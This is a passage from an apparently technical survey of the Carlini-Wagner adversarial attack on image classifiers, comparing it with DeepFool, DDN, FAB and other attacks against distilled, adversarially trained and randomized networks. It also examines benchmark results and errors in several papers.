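| Carlini-Wagner, random target | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Carlini-Wagner, hardest target | 2.60 | 0.51 | 2.22 |
| DeepFool (untargeted) | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

DeepFool accepts any wrong label, so it is fairest to compare it with the Carlini-Wagner attack on the easiest target label. DeepFool's perturbations were 1.6 times as long as the Carlini-Wagner attack's on MNIST, 5 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 times as long on ImageNet. Measuring that CIFAR-10 network's robustness with DeepFool would therefore have overstated it at least fivefold.

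Another reason the CIFAR-10 mean is probably a little low is that the network was only 80% accurate. An untargeted attack doesn't need to change an image the network already misclassifies, so the distance for that image is zero. If about a fifth of the distances are zero, the mean over the correctly classified images is nearer 0.21.

The MNIST means are also lower than those in the comparison of losses, where the same loss gave 6.03 for the hardest target. Random restarts may account for some of the difference, but they seem unlikely to have more than halved that mean, so the two sets of figures are best not compared directly.

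### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was the attack's first real test. In this defense, the developer trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. Its output probabilities become the labels for a second network of the same architecture, also trained at temperature T. At test time, the developer sets T back to 1.

The second network learns logits about T times larger to compensate for the division by T during training. Without this division at test time, it gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1. At T = 100, a logit gap of 10 becomes about 1,000, and the other class's probability, about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

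The original evaluation on MNIST had reported that the success rate of attacks fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner traced the failures of the earlier attacks to the size of the logits:

- DeepFool and the 2013 attack of Szegedy and colleagues used gradients of the softmax output, which had rounded to zero. The logarithm in the cross-entropy loss cannot recover a probability that the computer has already stored as zero.
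- An attack that alters as few pixels as possible failed even when it used logits. It gives a change in any logit the same importance, so it rejects a pixel that raises the target by 10 if that pixel also raises a hopeless class by 15. Larger logits make this flaw worse.
- The fast gradient sign method, which takes one step along the sign of the gradient, also met zero gradients. Dividing the logits by T restored the gradients, but the method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

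In their earlier note on distillation, Carlini and Wagner got the old few-pixel attack working again with two small changes. They divided the logits by T before the softmax and simplified the rule for picking pixels. On a distilled network, the attack then reached its chosen target on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels, so by this measure distillation added no robustness.

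The l2 attack needed no modification for distilled networks, because its margin loss uses logits directly and the search for c adjusts to their scale. It succeeded on every image against networks distilled at T = 100. The mean distortion for the easiest target was 1.7 on MNIST and 0.36 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.36 and 0.17 without distillation. Carlini and Wagner called the benefit of distillation marginal, which is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the distortion roughly doubled. Either the distilled network was slightly more robust or the attack found distortions further above the minimum, and it is impossible to tell which from attack results alone.

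### Comparison with exact minima

Measuring how much the attack still overestimates the smallest distortion requires computing the true minimum. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* with Reluplex, a solver for networks made of piecewise-linear units. Given an image and a distance, Reluplex either returns an adversarial example within that distance or proves that none exists. They ran a binary search between zero and the distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack until the interval was shorter than 0.001.

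The problem is NP-complete, so in practice the running time can increase sharply as the network grows. The experiment therefore used a small MNIST network, with three layers of 24 neurons and 97% accuracy, and an adversarially trained copy. It tested ten images with all nine wrong labels for each, giving 90 cases per network and norm. The table covers only the cases the solver finished, and its last column averages the reductions in the individual cases.

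| Network and norm | Cases finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, exact | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, l∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Six cases are too few to support the 34.9% figure. In the other rows, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average, but in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller.

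Local minima caused the errors. In the worst cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and settled near a more distant one. Moving the starting point slightly towards the true nearest example let gradient descent find it, but random starting steps did not help much. This suggests that the attack's random restarts would do little to fix the problem. When the attack did poorly on an image for one target, it often did poorly for others, so trying every target and keeping the closest result may leave much of the error in place.

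None of these figures is for the l2 norm. Reluplex works with linear equations and ReLU units, which can express l∞ and l1 distances but not the squares in an l2 distance, so the experiment used versions of the attack adapted to those two norms. The l2 gap could be smaller or larger. The network was also tiny, and the solver timed out on more than half of the l∞ cases for the ordinary network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the method as slow and unable to scale to large networks, though it cites later work that made it more efficient. The 12% figure suggests that the attack is not wildly wrong, but it is not a reliable correction factor.

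### What later attacks change

The search for c takes more computation than any other part of the attack. Carlini and Wagner reported that their attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier l2 attacks, though no single image took more than a few minutes. That is fast enough for an attacker with one image but too slow for a developer who wants to attack every training batch. The averaged-gradient attack is even slower because it computes several gradients per step.

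Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, recorded the best c for each image when running the attack on MNIST. The values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ (about 0.0005 to 32), and adversarially trained networks often needed higher ones.

Their own attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), has no c. It keeps a current radius ε, which starts at 1, and repeats four operations:

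1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, scale it to a fixed length and add it to the perturbation.
2. If the current image is already adversarial, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise, multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale the perturbation to length ε.
4. Clip the pixels to the valid range.

DDN returns the closest adversarial example it finds. It uses the gradient only to choose the direction of the perturbation and sets the length with the yes-or-no test in the second operation. In the two-input model with γ = 0.05, the radius shrinks until it first falls short of the boundary at step 34, then alternates between the two sides. One increase followed by one decrease multiplies the radius by 1 − γ², or 0.9975, so the search becomes finer than γ. By step 45 it has found an adversarial example at 0.2004. Dividing the logits by 1,000 would not change any of this, because DDN discards the length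 of the gradient. A distilled network could still stall DDN, however, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can round to zero, and rescaling cannot correct that.

Rony and colleagues reported that their DDN attack achieved distortions comparable to those of the Carlini-Wagner attack with about 100 times fewer iterations. On ImageNet, untargeted DDN did better than Carlini-Wagner and took under 10 minutes for 1,000 images, compared with over 35 hours.

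Three other minimum-distortion attacks also do without c:

- The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) adjusts a radius much as DDN does. Until its first success, however, it estimates how far away the boundary is by dividing the logit gap by the length of the gradient, which is the same calculation that gave 1/5 = 0.2 in the two-input model. Its steps get smaller during the run.
- The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) builds on DeepFool's linear approximation. It projects the current point onto the approximate boundary while respecting the pixel limits, and pulls each step towards the original image. After crossing the boundary, it moves part of the way back and continues, where DeepFool would stop.
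- The Brendel-Bethge attack works from the other side. It starts at an image that the network already misclassifies, which may be far from x, and finds the boundary between the two. It then moves along the boundary towards x, using the gradient to tell which way the boundary runs.

FAB is widely used because it is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, as Croce and Hein (2022) describe in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*.

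### Where the attack ranks now

*AttackBench* compared all of these attacks in 2024, limiting each to 2,000 combined forward and backward passes per image, or about 1,000 ordinary steps. All attacks were untargeted, and most ran with their library's default settings.

No solver can compute exact minima for networks of this size, so the benchmark uses the shortest distance that any of its attacks found for each image. An attack's score compares its curve of robust accuracy with the curve for those shortest distances:

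score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the best curve, respectively, up to ε₀. A score of 100% means the attack matched the shortest known distance on every image.

If the shortest known distances were all 10% lower than the ten distances in the earlier example (0, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1.4), ε₀ would be 1.26, the two areas would be 0.631 and 0.581, and the attack would score 91%. One very robust image can raise ε₀ and push every score towards 100%, so a score of 96% does not mean that the distances are 4% too long. The shortest known distances are also only upper bounds on the true minima.

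The table gives scores for two CIFAR-10 networks, one undefended and one adversarially trained. AdvLib, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks are attack libraries, like Foolbox.

| Attack and library | Score, undefended | Score, adversarially trained | Forward / backward passes, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0% | 97.9% | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| FMN, AdvLib | 97.5% | 93.7% | 1,000 / 1,000 |
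| FAB, AdvLib | 96.9% | 97.4% | 361 / 1,620 |
| Brendel-Bethge, Foolbox | 26.5% | 78.5% | 634 / 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, AdvLib | 96.0% | 81.3% | 999 / 999 |
| Carlini-Wagner, Foolbox | 95.8% | 77.0% | 780 / 780 |
| Carlini-Wagner, CleverHans | 95.5% | 95.2% | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ART | 84.8% | 88.6% | 475 / 1,524 |
| Carlini-Wagner, TorchAttacks | 65.3% | 44.8% | 201 / 201 |

On the undefended network, the better versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack scored slightly below the best attacks. Across all five CIFAR-10 networks in the benchmark, its best version averaged about 82%, near the middle of the fifteen l2 attacks, while DDN averaged 93%. It fell furthest behind DDN on a network with a certified defence, where the AdvLib version scored 58.2% and DDN 88.7%. On a network designed to obfuscate its gradients, however, the AdvLib version scored 79.0%, far above the 1.2% scored by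 AdvLib's FAB.

The equal limits put the Carlini-Wagner attack at a disadvantage. With Foolbox's defaults, it can take 90,000 steps per image, about 90 times the benchmark's limit, so *AttackBench* had to shorten its search for c. The ranking shows that the attack is inefficient, but not how close it comes to the smallest distortion with its full number of steps.

The differences between libraries are larger than those between many of the attacks. All five Carlini-Wagner versions succeeded on at least 99% of the images for both networks in the table, yet their scores on the adversarially trained network range from 44.8% to 95.2%. A reported success rate of 100% would not show this difference. On the undefended network, the TorchAttacks version used only about a fifth of the available steps. The ART version computes the gradients of the two logits separately, so it needs extra backward passes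 and completes fewer steps.

Some of the benchmark's low scores are weak evidence of how well the algorithm works. The Brendel-Bethge attack made no backward passes on the undefended network and succeeded on only 5.4% of images, roughly the share that the network misclassifies without an attack. It apparently never found a starting point, so it never began moving along the boundary. Scores are also unreliable when an attack mostly fails. One version of another attack succeeded on 5.2% of images after a single forward pass and still scored 66.2%, though the formula should give it a score near zero.

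Nearly all of the best-performing attacks normalize or project the gradient, so its length does not affect the step size, and the top-ranked ones reduce their step size during the run. Few of them use Adam. Attacks designed to minimize distortion are not automatically better at finding the smallest one. APGD, a fixed-budget version of PGD with adaptive steps, tied with DDN on CIFAR-10 once the benchmark added a search for the smallest successful budget.

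### What too few steps do to a reported distortion

A suitable c can appear to fail if the run has too few steps. The table shows the shortest successful distance that plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 finds in the two-input model. The true minimum is 0.2, and gradient descent would find it with any c above 0.08, given enough steps.

| Steps | c = 0.1 | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
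| 10 | fails | 0.217 | 0.417 |
| 50 | fails | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.201 |

With 10 or 50 steps, the attack doesn't reach the boundary at c = 0.1, so the binary search tries larger values. At c = 10, ten steps are too few for the attack to come back from its long first step, so the reported distortion is more than twice the minimum. With 50 steps, the larger values of c don't increase the reported distortion here, but where the boundary is curved, extra steps may not correct for a c that is too large.

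Trying too few values of c causes similar errors. The four-value search from the two-input example runs from 0.01 to 10, so it would fail on an MNIST image that needs a c of 32. For an image whose best c is 0.0005, the search's smallest value is 20 times too large.

These errors can shift the mean distortion in opposite directions. A perturbation larger than necessary raises it. An image on which the attack fails counts as robust at every budget, which raises robust accuracy, but it is left out of a mean taken only over successes, so that mean can fall as the attack gets worse. Rerunning the attack on some images with several times as many steps and more values of c can reveal both problems. If the distances shrink or failures become successes, the original run was too short.

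## The attack against adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for changes up to a fixed size, but the Carlini-Wagner attack sets no limit on the size of the change. With enough steps, it should succeed on every image, whether the classifier is robust or fragile. A success rate below 100% usually means that the search got stuck. Robustness should instead be compared by the distance between each image and its adversarial example, which is larger when the classifier is harder to fool.

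### Reading the distances

Rony and colleagues ran the untargeted attack on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 9 values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each. The first network had ordinary training, and the second was the l∞-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Rony and colleagues trained the third on the closest adversarial examples that their DDN attack found, scaling down any perturbation with an l2 norm above 1 to a norm of 1. Mądry and colleagues instead train on the point with the highest loss inside the budget. The DDN-trained network classified 89.0% of clean images correctly.

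| Training | Success rate | Mean l2 distance | Median l2 distance | Accuracy at l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.2% |
| Adversarial, l∞ | 100% | 0.691 | 0.605 | 57.1% |
| Adversarial, l2 | 100% | 0.886 | 0.825 | 67.9% |

The attack always succeeded, but it needed perturbations about five times as long for the l∞-trained network as for the ordinary one, and more than six times as long for the l2-trained one. The success rates alone therefore don't show that adversarial training made the networks harder to attack.

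If misclassified images count as distance zero, the median distance is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. The l∞-trained network's accuracy falls from 87.3% on clean images to 57.1% at a budget of 0.5 and 50% at 0.605. At a budget of 1.0 it is 24.4%, based on the closest example that any of three attacks found. A perturbation of length 0.605 is still small. Spread evenly over the image, it changes each value by just under 3 of the 255 levels.

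The mean is harder to interpret because it equals the area under the whole curve, so it also depends on budgets far larger than anyone would consider a small change. In Rony and colleagues' results for the same l∞-trained network, DeepFool's mean distance was 1.49, more than twice the Carlini-Wagner attack's. But the network's robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 was 64.7% under DeepFool, only 7.6 percentage points higher than under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Most of the extra distance must come from images on which both attacks needed a distance above 0.5. Adversarial training has a definite budget, so accuracy at that budget is more useful for comparison than the mean.

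At very large distances, the network may not be wrong. On MNIST, some of the adversarial examples for Rony and colleagues' robust network look like another digit, such as a 0 that has become a 6. A human would give these the same label as the network does, so the right-hand end of the curve no longer measures only errors.

### How far to trust the distances

The Carlini-Wagner attack did well on the two robust CIFAR-10 networks. Taking the closest adversarial example found by Carlini-Wagner, DDN or DeepFool for each image lowered accuracy at an l2 perturbation size of 0.5 by only 1 percentage point for the l∞-trained network and 0.3 points for the l2-trained one, compared with using Carlini-Wagner alone.

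The results were different for the l∞-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. At an l2 budget of 1.5, the Carlini-Wagner attack left 73.0% accuracy and DDN 69.9%, but the three attacks together left 67.3%. The mean distance fell from 2.08 with the Carlini-Wagner attack alone to 1.69 with all three. Each attack evidently missed close adversarial examples that another one found, which is a reason to suspect gradient masking.

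Croce and Hein (2019) came to the same suspicion using the FAB attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. They tested an ordinary, an l∞-trained and an l2-trained network on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, at five l2 budgets each. On average across these 30 cases, accuracy was 45.1% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. In the worst case, the Carlini-Wagner attack overstated robust accuracy by 65.4 points compared with the best attack.

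This average is a poor guide to how the attack does on a typical robust network. The Carlini-Wagner attack trailed the best attack by 9.65 points on average, or about 290 points over the 30 cases. Five of those cases use the l∞-trained MNIST network, and gaps of nearly 60 points on those five could account for the whole total. Croce and Hein report that standard gradient attacks fail on this network under l2 and that FAB beat the others by a large margin. An l2 distance from the Carlini-Wagner attack is therefore fairly good evidence for the CIFAR-10 networks above but weak evidence for an l∞-trained MNIST network.

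### The shapes of the two balls

The l∞-trained network in the table was not trained on l2 attacks. Its expected robustness to them depends partly on geometry.

The l∞ ball around an image is a cube. With a budget of 0.031, its faces are 0.031 from the centre, while its corners are about 1.72 away in l2 distance. An l2 ball extends equally far in every direction. To compare budgets of similar size, Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training*, chose the l2 radius r that gives both balls the same volume. In n dimensions this is

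r = (2ε/√π) · Γ(n/2 + 1)^(1/n) ≈ 0.48 · ε · √n

where ε is the l∞ budget and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.031, r is 0.83. This l2 ball allows a change of 0.83 to a single value, 27 times as much as the cube does. But it stops less than halfway to the cube's corners.

A circle and a square of equal area overlap over about 91% of that area, but an l2 ball and a cube of equal volume in 3,072 dimensions barely overlap. The coordinates of a random point in the cube are spread evenly between −0.031 and 0.031, so each squared coordinate averages 0.031²/3. The point's distance from the center is therefore close to 0.031 × √(3072/3) = 0.99, and varies by only about 0.008. The l2 ball has a radius of 0.83, so almost every point of the cube is outside it.

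Araujo and colleagues put an upper bound of 10⁻⁵⁷⁸ on the shared fraction for CIFAR-10, but their proof uses 2/3 as the average square of a number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, when the correct value is 1/3. Araujo's doctoral thesis, *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021), reworks the same material with the correct value and gets e⁻²⁹·⁷⁶, or about 10⁻¹³. The fraction is negligible with either figure.

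From this, Araujo and colleagues argue that even a perfect l∞ defence is unlikely to help against l2 attacks. This is right as a claim about guarantees, and it can be shown without comparing volumes. Changing one value by slightly more than 0.031 moves the input outside the cube, so perfect protection inside the cube guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.031. Conversely, perfect protection inside the l2 ball guarantees an l∞ radius of 0.83/√3072, or 0.015, about half the usual budget.

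The argument is much weaker as a prediction about real networks, because adversarial examples are not random points in a ball and their length matters a great deal. A perturbation of length 0.83 in a random direction changes some value by around 0.055, which puts it outside the cube. But the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a mean length of only 0.134 on the ordinary network. A perturbation that short in a random direction changes no value by much more than 0.009, so it is well inside both balls. Training also has an effect outside the cube. The l∞-trained network kept 57.1% accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5, which is 16 times the guaranteed radius.

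### Where the adversarial examples were

Araujo and colleagues tested their argument on CIFAR-10 by counting how many l2 adversarial examples fell inside the l∞ ball, before and after l∞ adversarial training. They used both PGD (20 iterations, with an l2 budget of 0.83) and the Carlini-Wagner attack (60 iterations), and the two sets of figures should be interpreted quite differently.

| Attack | Measurement | Ordinary training | l∞ adversarial training |
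|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l2 | Examples inside the l∞ ball | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, l2 | Mean l∞ norm | 0.075 | 0.2 |
| PGD, l2 | Accuracy left | 0% | 37% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Examples inside both balls | 70% | 29% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Accuracy left | 0% | 0% |

PGD was almost certain to produce few examples inside the l∞ ball, because it used its whole budget. Every perturbation had an l2 length of 0.83, and one that long leaves the ball unless it is spread very evenly. The count of examples inside the ball also includes some that failed to fool the network. Araujo and colleagues conclude from the two zeros that l∞ training is unnecessary against these examples, but their own accuracy figures contradict this. The l∞-trained network kept 37% accuracy, while the ordinary one kept none. A network trained against l2 attacks kept 52%, so l∞ training provided about 70% of the benefit of training in the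 attack's own norm.

The reverse experiment had a similar outcome. Under PGD with an l∞ budget of 0.031, l2 training raised accuracy from 0% to 37%, compared with 43% for l∞ training. The mean l2 length of these examples rose from 1.4 to 1.64, close to the 1.72 of the corners. (The paper's table lists all of them as inside the l2 ball, which is impossible at those lengths. Two of its row labels appear to have been switched.)

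The Carlini-Wagner counts are more informative because the attack looks for short perturbations and doesn't have to use up a budget. On the ordinary network, 70% of its examples were inside both balls, compared with only 29% after l∞ training. This drop would be expected if training pushed the decision boundary out of the cube, so that the attack had to go further or find a direction in which the cube is narrow.

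Araujo and colleagues misread the 0% accuracy as evidence that l∞ training gives no extra robustness against the Carlini-Wagner attack. They state no distance limit for that attack, and without one, 0% accuracy means only that the attack had a 100% success rate. Their l2-trained network also had 0% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, although it kept 52% under PGD at an l2 budget of 0.83. A mismatch of norms cannot explain that result, because the training and the attack both used l2. The paper's higher Carlini-Wagner accuracies for networks with added noise therefore need a separate explanation.

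The paper's text and table describe the other 71% of examples differently. The table places them outside the intersection of the l∞ and l2 balls, which could include examples outside both. The text places them outside the l∞ ball but inside the l2 ball, which would make the 0% meaningful because every example would be within an l2 distance of 0.83 from its image. That is hard to believe, because three attacks with far more steps left 24.4% of images correctly classified at a budget of 1.0 on a similar l∞-trained network.

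The thesis drops the row of Carlini-Wagner accuracies and replaces the counts with a chart for a range of l2 radii, which puts examples outside both balls in a separate category. Araujo still describes the l2 robustness of l∞-trained networks as almost null and says that the examples stay at the same l2 distance after training. The fivefold increase that Rony and colleagues measured is strong evidence against both claims. The more modest conclusion that still holds is that l∞ training protects against l2 attacks less well than l2 training does.

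### The margin loss inside PGD

Many papers on adversarial training report a "CW" result obtained by running PGD with the Carlini-Wagner margin loss in place of the cross-entropy loss. PGD then raises the highest wrong logit relative to the correct one and projects back into the ball after each step. This version has no distance term, trade-off constant c or binary search, so it gives robust accuracy at one budget, usually in l∞, rather than minimum distortion.

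The reason for the swap is visible in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. For an image with the correct label y, it is

Σ over j ≠ y of F(x)ⱼ · (∇Z(x)ⱼ − ∇Z(x)ᵧ)

In the cross-entropy gradient, each wrong class contributes a term that closes its own logit gap, weighted by its probability. In the earlier example with logits of 7 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for ship, the weights are about 0.047 for dog and 0.002 for ship. With logits as large as a distilled network's, these weights round to zero and PGD stalls. The margin loss avoids this problem because its gradient, ∇Z(x)ⱼ − ∇Z(x)ᵧ for the leading wrong class j, is not multiplied by a probability.

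Croce and Hein give an extreme example, a CIFAR-10 network trained with a new loss function instead of adversarial training. It appeared to keep 90.2% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy at an l∞ budget of 8/255. When they divided its logits by a million, which doesn't change its predictions, the same attack reduced its accuracy to 12.9%. A larger step size reduced it further to 2.5%. FAB, which uses differences between logits, reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling.

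For adversarially trained networks the effect is much smaller. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, compared both losses over 20 steps of PGD at an l∞ budget of 8/255, and also ran AutoAttack. The networks in this table all use TRADES:

| Data and network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 53.8% | 51.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 56.8% | 54.5% | 52.7% |
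| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 32.1% | 28.9% | 26.9% |

PGD with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by 2 to 3 points more than ordinary PGD did, and AutoAttack lowered it by another 2 to 3 points. PGD with the margin loss is therefore a slightly stronger test, but it does not replace a set of different attacks.

Results reported under the Carlini-Wagner name can measure different things. For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, Jin and colleagues report 51.8% under "CW-20", and Araujo and colleagues report 0% under "C&W". The first figure is accuracy at a fixed l∞ budget and the second is the success rate of an l2 attack with no stated limit, so comparing them would be meaningless.

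### Training against several norms

If robustness carries over only partly from one norm to another, the obvious response is to train against several. The most direct method, MAX, runs a separate attack for each norm and trains on whichever result has the highest loss:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over p of max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ εₚ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here p ranges over the chosen norms, each with its own budget εₚ. Araujo and colleagues tried this with l2 and l∞, and also tried picking one of the two norms at random, which did better. The random variant had 55% accuracy under PGD at an l2 budget of 0.83 and 40% at an l∞ budget of 0.031, compared with 37% and 43% for training in l∞ alone. Clean accuracy fell from 85% to 80%.

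Most later work adds the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Networks trained against l∞ attacks are weakest in this norm. In their 2022 paper, Croce and Hein fine-tuned an l∞-trained ResNet-18 for three passes over the training data with several methods. "All three" is the share of images that withstood the attacks in every norm.

| Method | Clean | l∞, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 | All three | Seconds per pass |
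|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
| SAT | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| MAX | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

SAT picks a random norm for each batch. MSD runs a single attack but tries a step in each norm at every iteration and keeps the one that raises the loss most. E-AT, Croce and Hein's own method, trains only on l1 and l∞ examples. All four raise accuracy against the three norms together from 7.7% to over 40%, but they lower clean accuracy by up to 1.5 points and accuracy under l∞ by 3 to 5 points. The four methods differ little except in running time.

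E-AT's result under l2 is surprising because it uses no l2 examples. Croce and Hein explain it geometrically. If a classifier is robust throughout an l1 ball of radius 12 and an l∞ ball of radius 8/255, the largest l2 ball that fits inside their union has a radius of only 0.22. If the classifier is linear, it is also robust throughout an l2 ball of radius 0.61, which is more than the usual budget of 0.5. Its boundary is flat, so if both balls are on one side of it, every point on a straight line between them is on that side too, and the larger l2 ball fits inside the region that includes those points. Neural networks are not linear, but those with ReLU units are piecewise linear, and Croce and Hein conjecture that the result holds approximately for them. The rise from 59.8% to 68.1% in the table fits the conjecture.

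It also suggests where the shortcut should stop working, and the comparison by Jin and colleagues is consistent with this. They used the same l1 and l∞ budgets but an l2 budget of 1.5, far above 0.61. At that budget, Croce and Hein's method had 83.5% clean accuracy but only 25.5% accuracy against all three norms, and accuracy was lowest against l2 attacks. MAX, which does train on l2 examples, reached 35.6% against all three norms, but its clean accuracy was 74.6%. The best result, 37.5% against all three norms with 74.9% clean accuracy, came from combining a 2024 method by Jiang and Singh with Jin and colleagues' own addition, a penalty on correlations between the network's weights. The penalty contributed only 0.4 points.

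With an l∞ budget of 2/255 and an l2 budget of 0.5, the same combination reached 59.9% accuracy against all three norms and 87.1% on clean images. The 59.9% is not an improvement on the 51% that Croce and Hein reported in 2022, because they used an l∞ budget four times as large and a much bigger network. Accuracy against several norms depends on every budget, so results from two papers are comparable only if all the budgets match.

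Results for l2 alone are higher. Jin and colleagues' ResNet-18 kept 69.4% accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5, measured only against 20-step PGD. The best classifier in Scionis and colleagues' tests kept 77.1% against stronger attacks.

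## What it means to fool a randomized classifier

An adversarially trained network always gives the same image the same label, so one forward pass shows whether an attack has succeeded. A classifier that adds noise at test time may label an image correctly on one pass and wrongly on the next. The smallest distortion that fools it therefore depends on how often it must mislabel the image for the attack to count as a success.

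### Noise in training, at test time, or both

Noise added only during training affects the weights, but the trained classifier is still deterministic, so the attack's success check means the same thing as it does for an ordinary network.

Adding noise only at test time works with any existing network, but a network trained without noise stays accurate only when the noise is weak. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, added uniform noise to the inputs of a CIFAR-10 network with 93.6% clean accuracy. Accuracy fell to 92.6% at a noise level of 0.03 and to 70.7% at 0.1.

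Stronger noise has to be added during training as well as at test time. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, put a layer of Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer in both phases and combined the outputs of several passes. When they left the noise out of training, accuracy was about 20% even without an attack. When they left it out at test time, the network did worse under weak Carlini-Wagner attacks than the full method did.

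### Three targets

Let p be the probability, over the random noise, that the classifier mislabels the altered image x′. An attack on a randomized classifier can have any of three targets:

- One random draw. The attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels x′ on a single pass. An attacker who can submit x′ N times needs only one error, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.
- The average accuracy over draws. The expected accuracy on x′ is 1 − p, and the attack tries to raise p to a chosen level, such as 95%.
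- The majority vote. The classifier runs many passes and outputs the most common label, and the attack succeeds if a wrong class gets the most votes.

Suppose a single pass gives the wrong class with probability p. With two classes and a very large number of passes, the vote changes when p reaches 50%. With more classes, the vote can still be correct at a higher p, because the wrong votes may be split between several classes.

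Liu and colleagues add up the probabilities from each pass instead of counting votes, which can give a different label. Suppose two passes give the correct class a probability of 0.55 and a third gives it 0.01, with the rest going to one other class. The correct class wins the vote two to one, but its mean probability is 0.37, so the other class has the larger sum.

The two-input model from earlier shows how far apart the three targets are. Its logit gap at the original input is 1, and the gap closes by 5 per unit of distance in the best direction. Now let the classifier add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 to each input. The noise changes the gap by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so at distance s the error rate is

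p = Φ((5s − 1)/0.5) = Φ(10s − 2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Distance s | Average error rate p | At least one error in 101 passes | Majority of 101 passes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.18 | 42% | 100% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.22 | 58% | 100% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
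| 0.364 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

An attacker who needs only one error and can keep trying doesn't have to alter the input. Fooling the vote 95% of the time takes a distortion of 0.22, and fooling a single pass 95% of the time takes 0.364. If a paper reports "the minimum distortion" of this classifier without saying what counts as fooling it, the number could refer to any of these cases.

Voting makes the classifier more reliable at distances below 0.2 and less reliable above that. Liu and colleagues saw a similar crossover on CIFAR-10. Combining 50 passes raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points over a single pass under weak Carlini-Wagner attacks, but lowered it once the average distortion exceeded about 0.93. They conjecture that most passes are wrong under strong attacks, so combining them removes the occasional correct prediction.

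The first target is realistic when an attacker can easily make many queries and needs only one error, such as when trying to get a file past a filter. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this target on randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes. For comparison, they used a version that reuses the same noise for every prediction, so resubmitting an image never changes its label. The randomized version's accuracy fell below the fixed version's as the attacker made more attempts, even with 100 copies per vote.

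They argue that a classifier with fixed noise is right with probability 1 − p, averaged over the choice of noise, while one that draws fresh noise each time is right N times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is never larger. This holds on average but not for every image, because an unlucky choice of fixed noise can make the classifier permanently wrong on some images.

### How the plain attack goes wrong

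The original Carlini-Wagner attack computes one forward and one backward pass per step. On a randomized classifier, each pass uses a fresh draw of the noise, which causes a series of errors.

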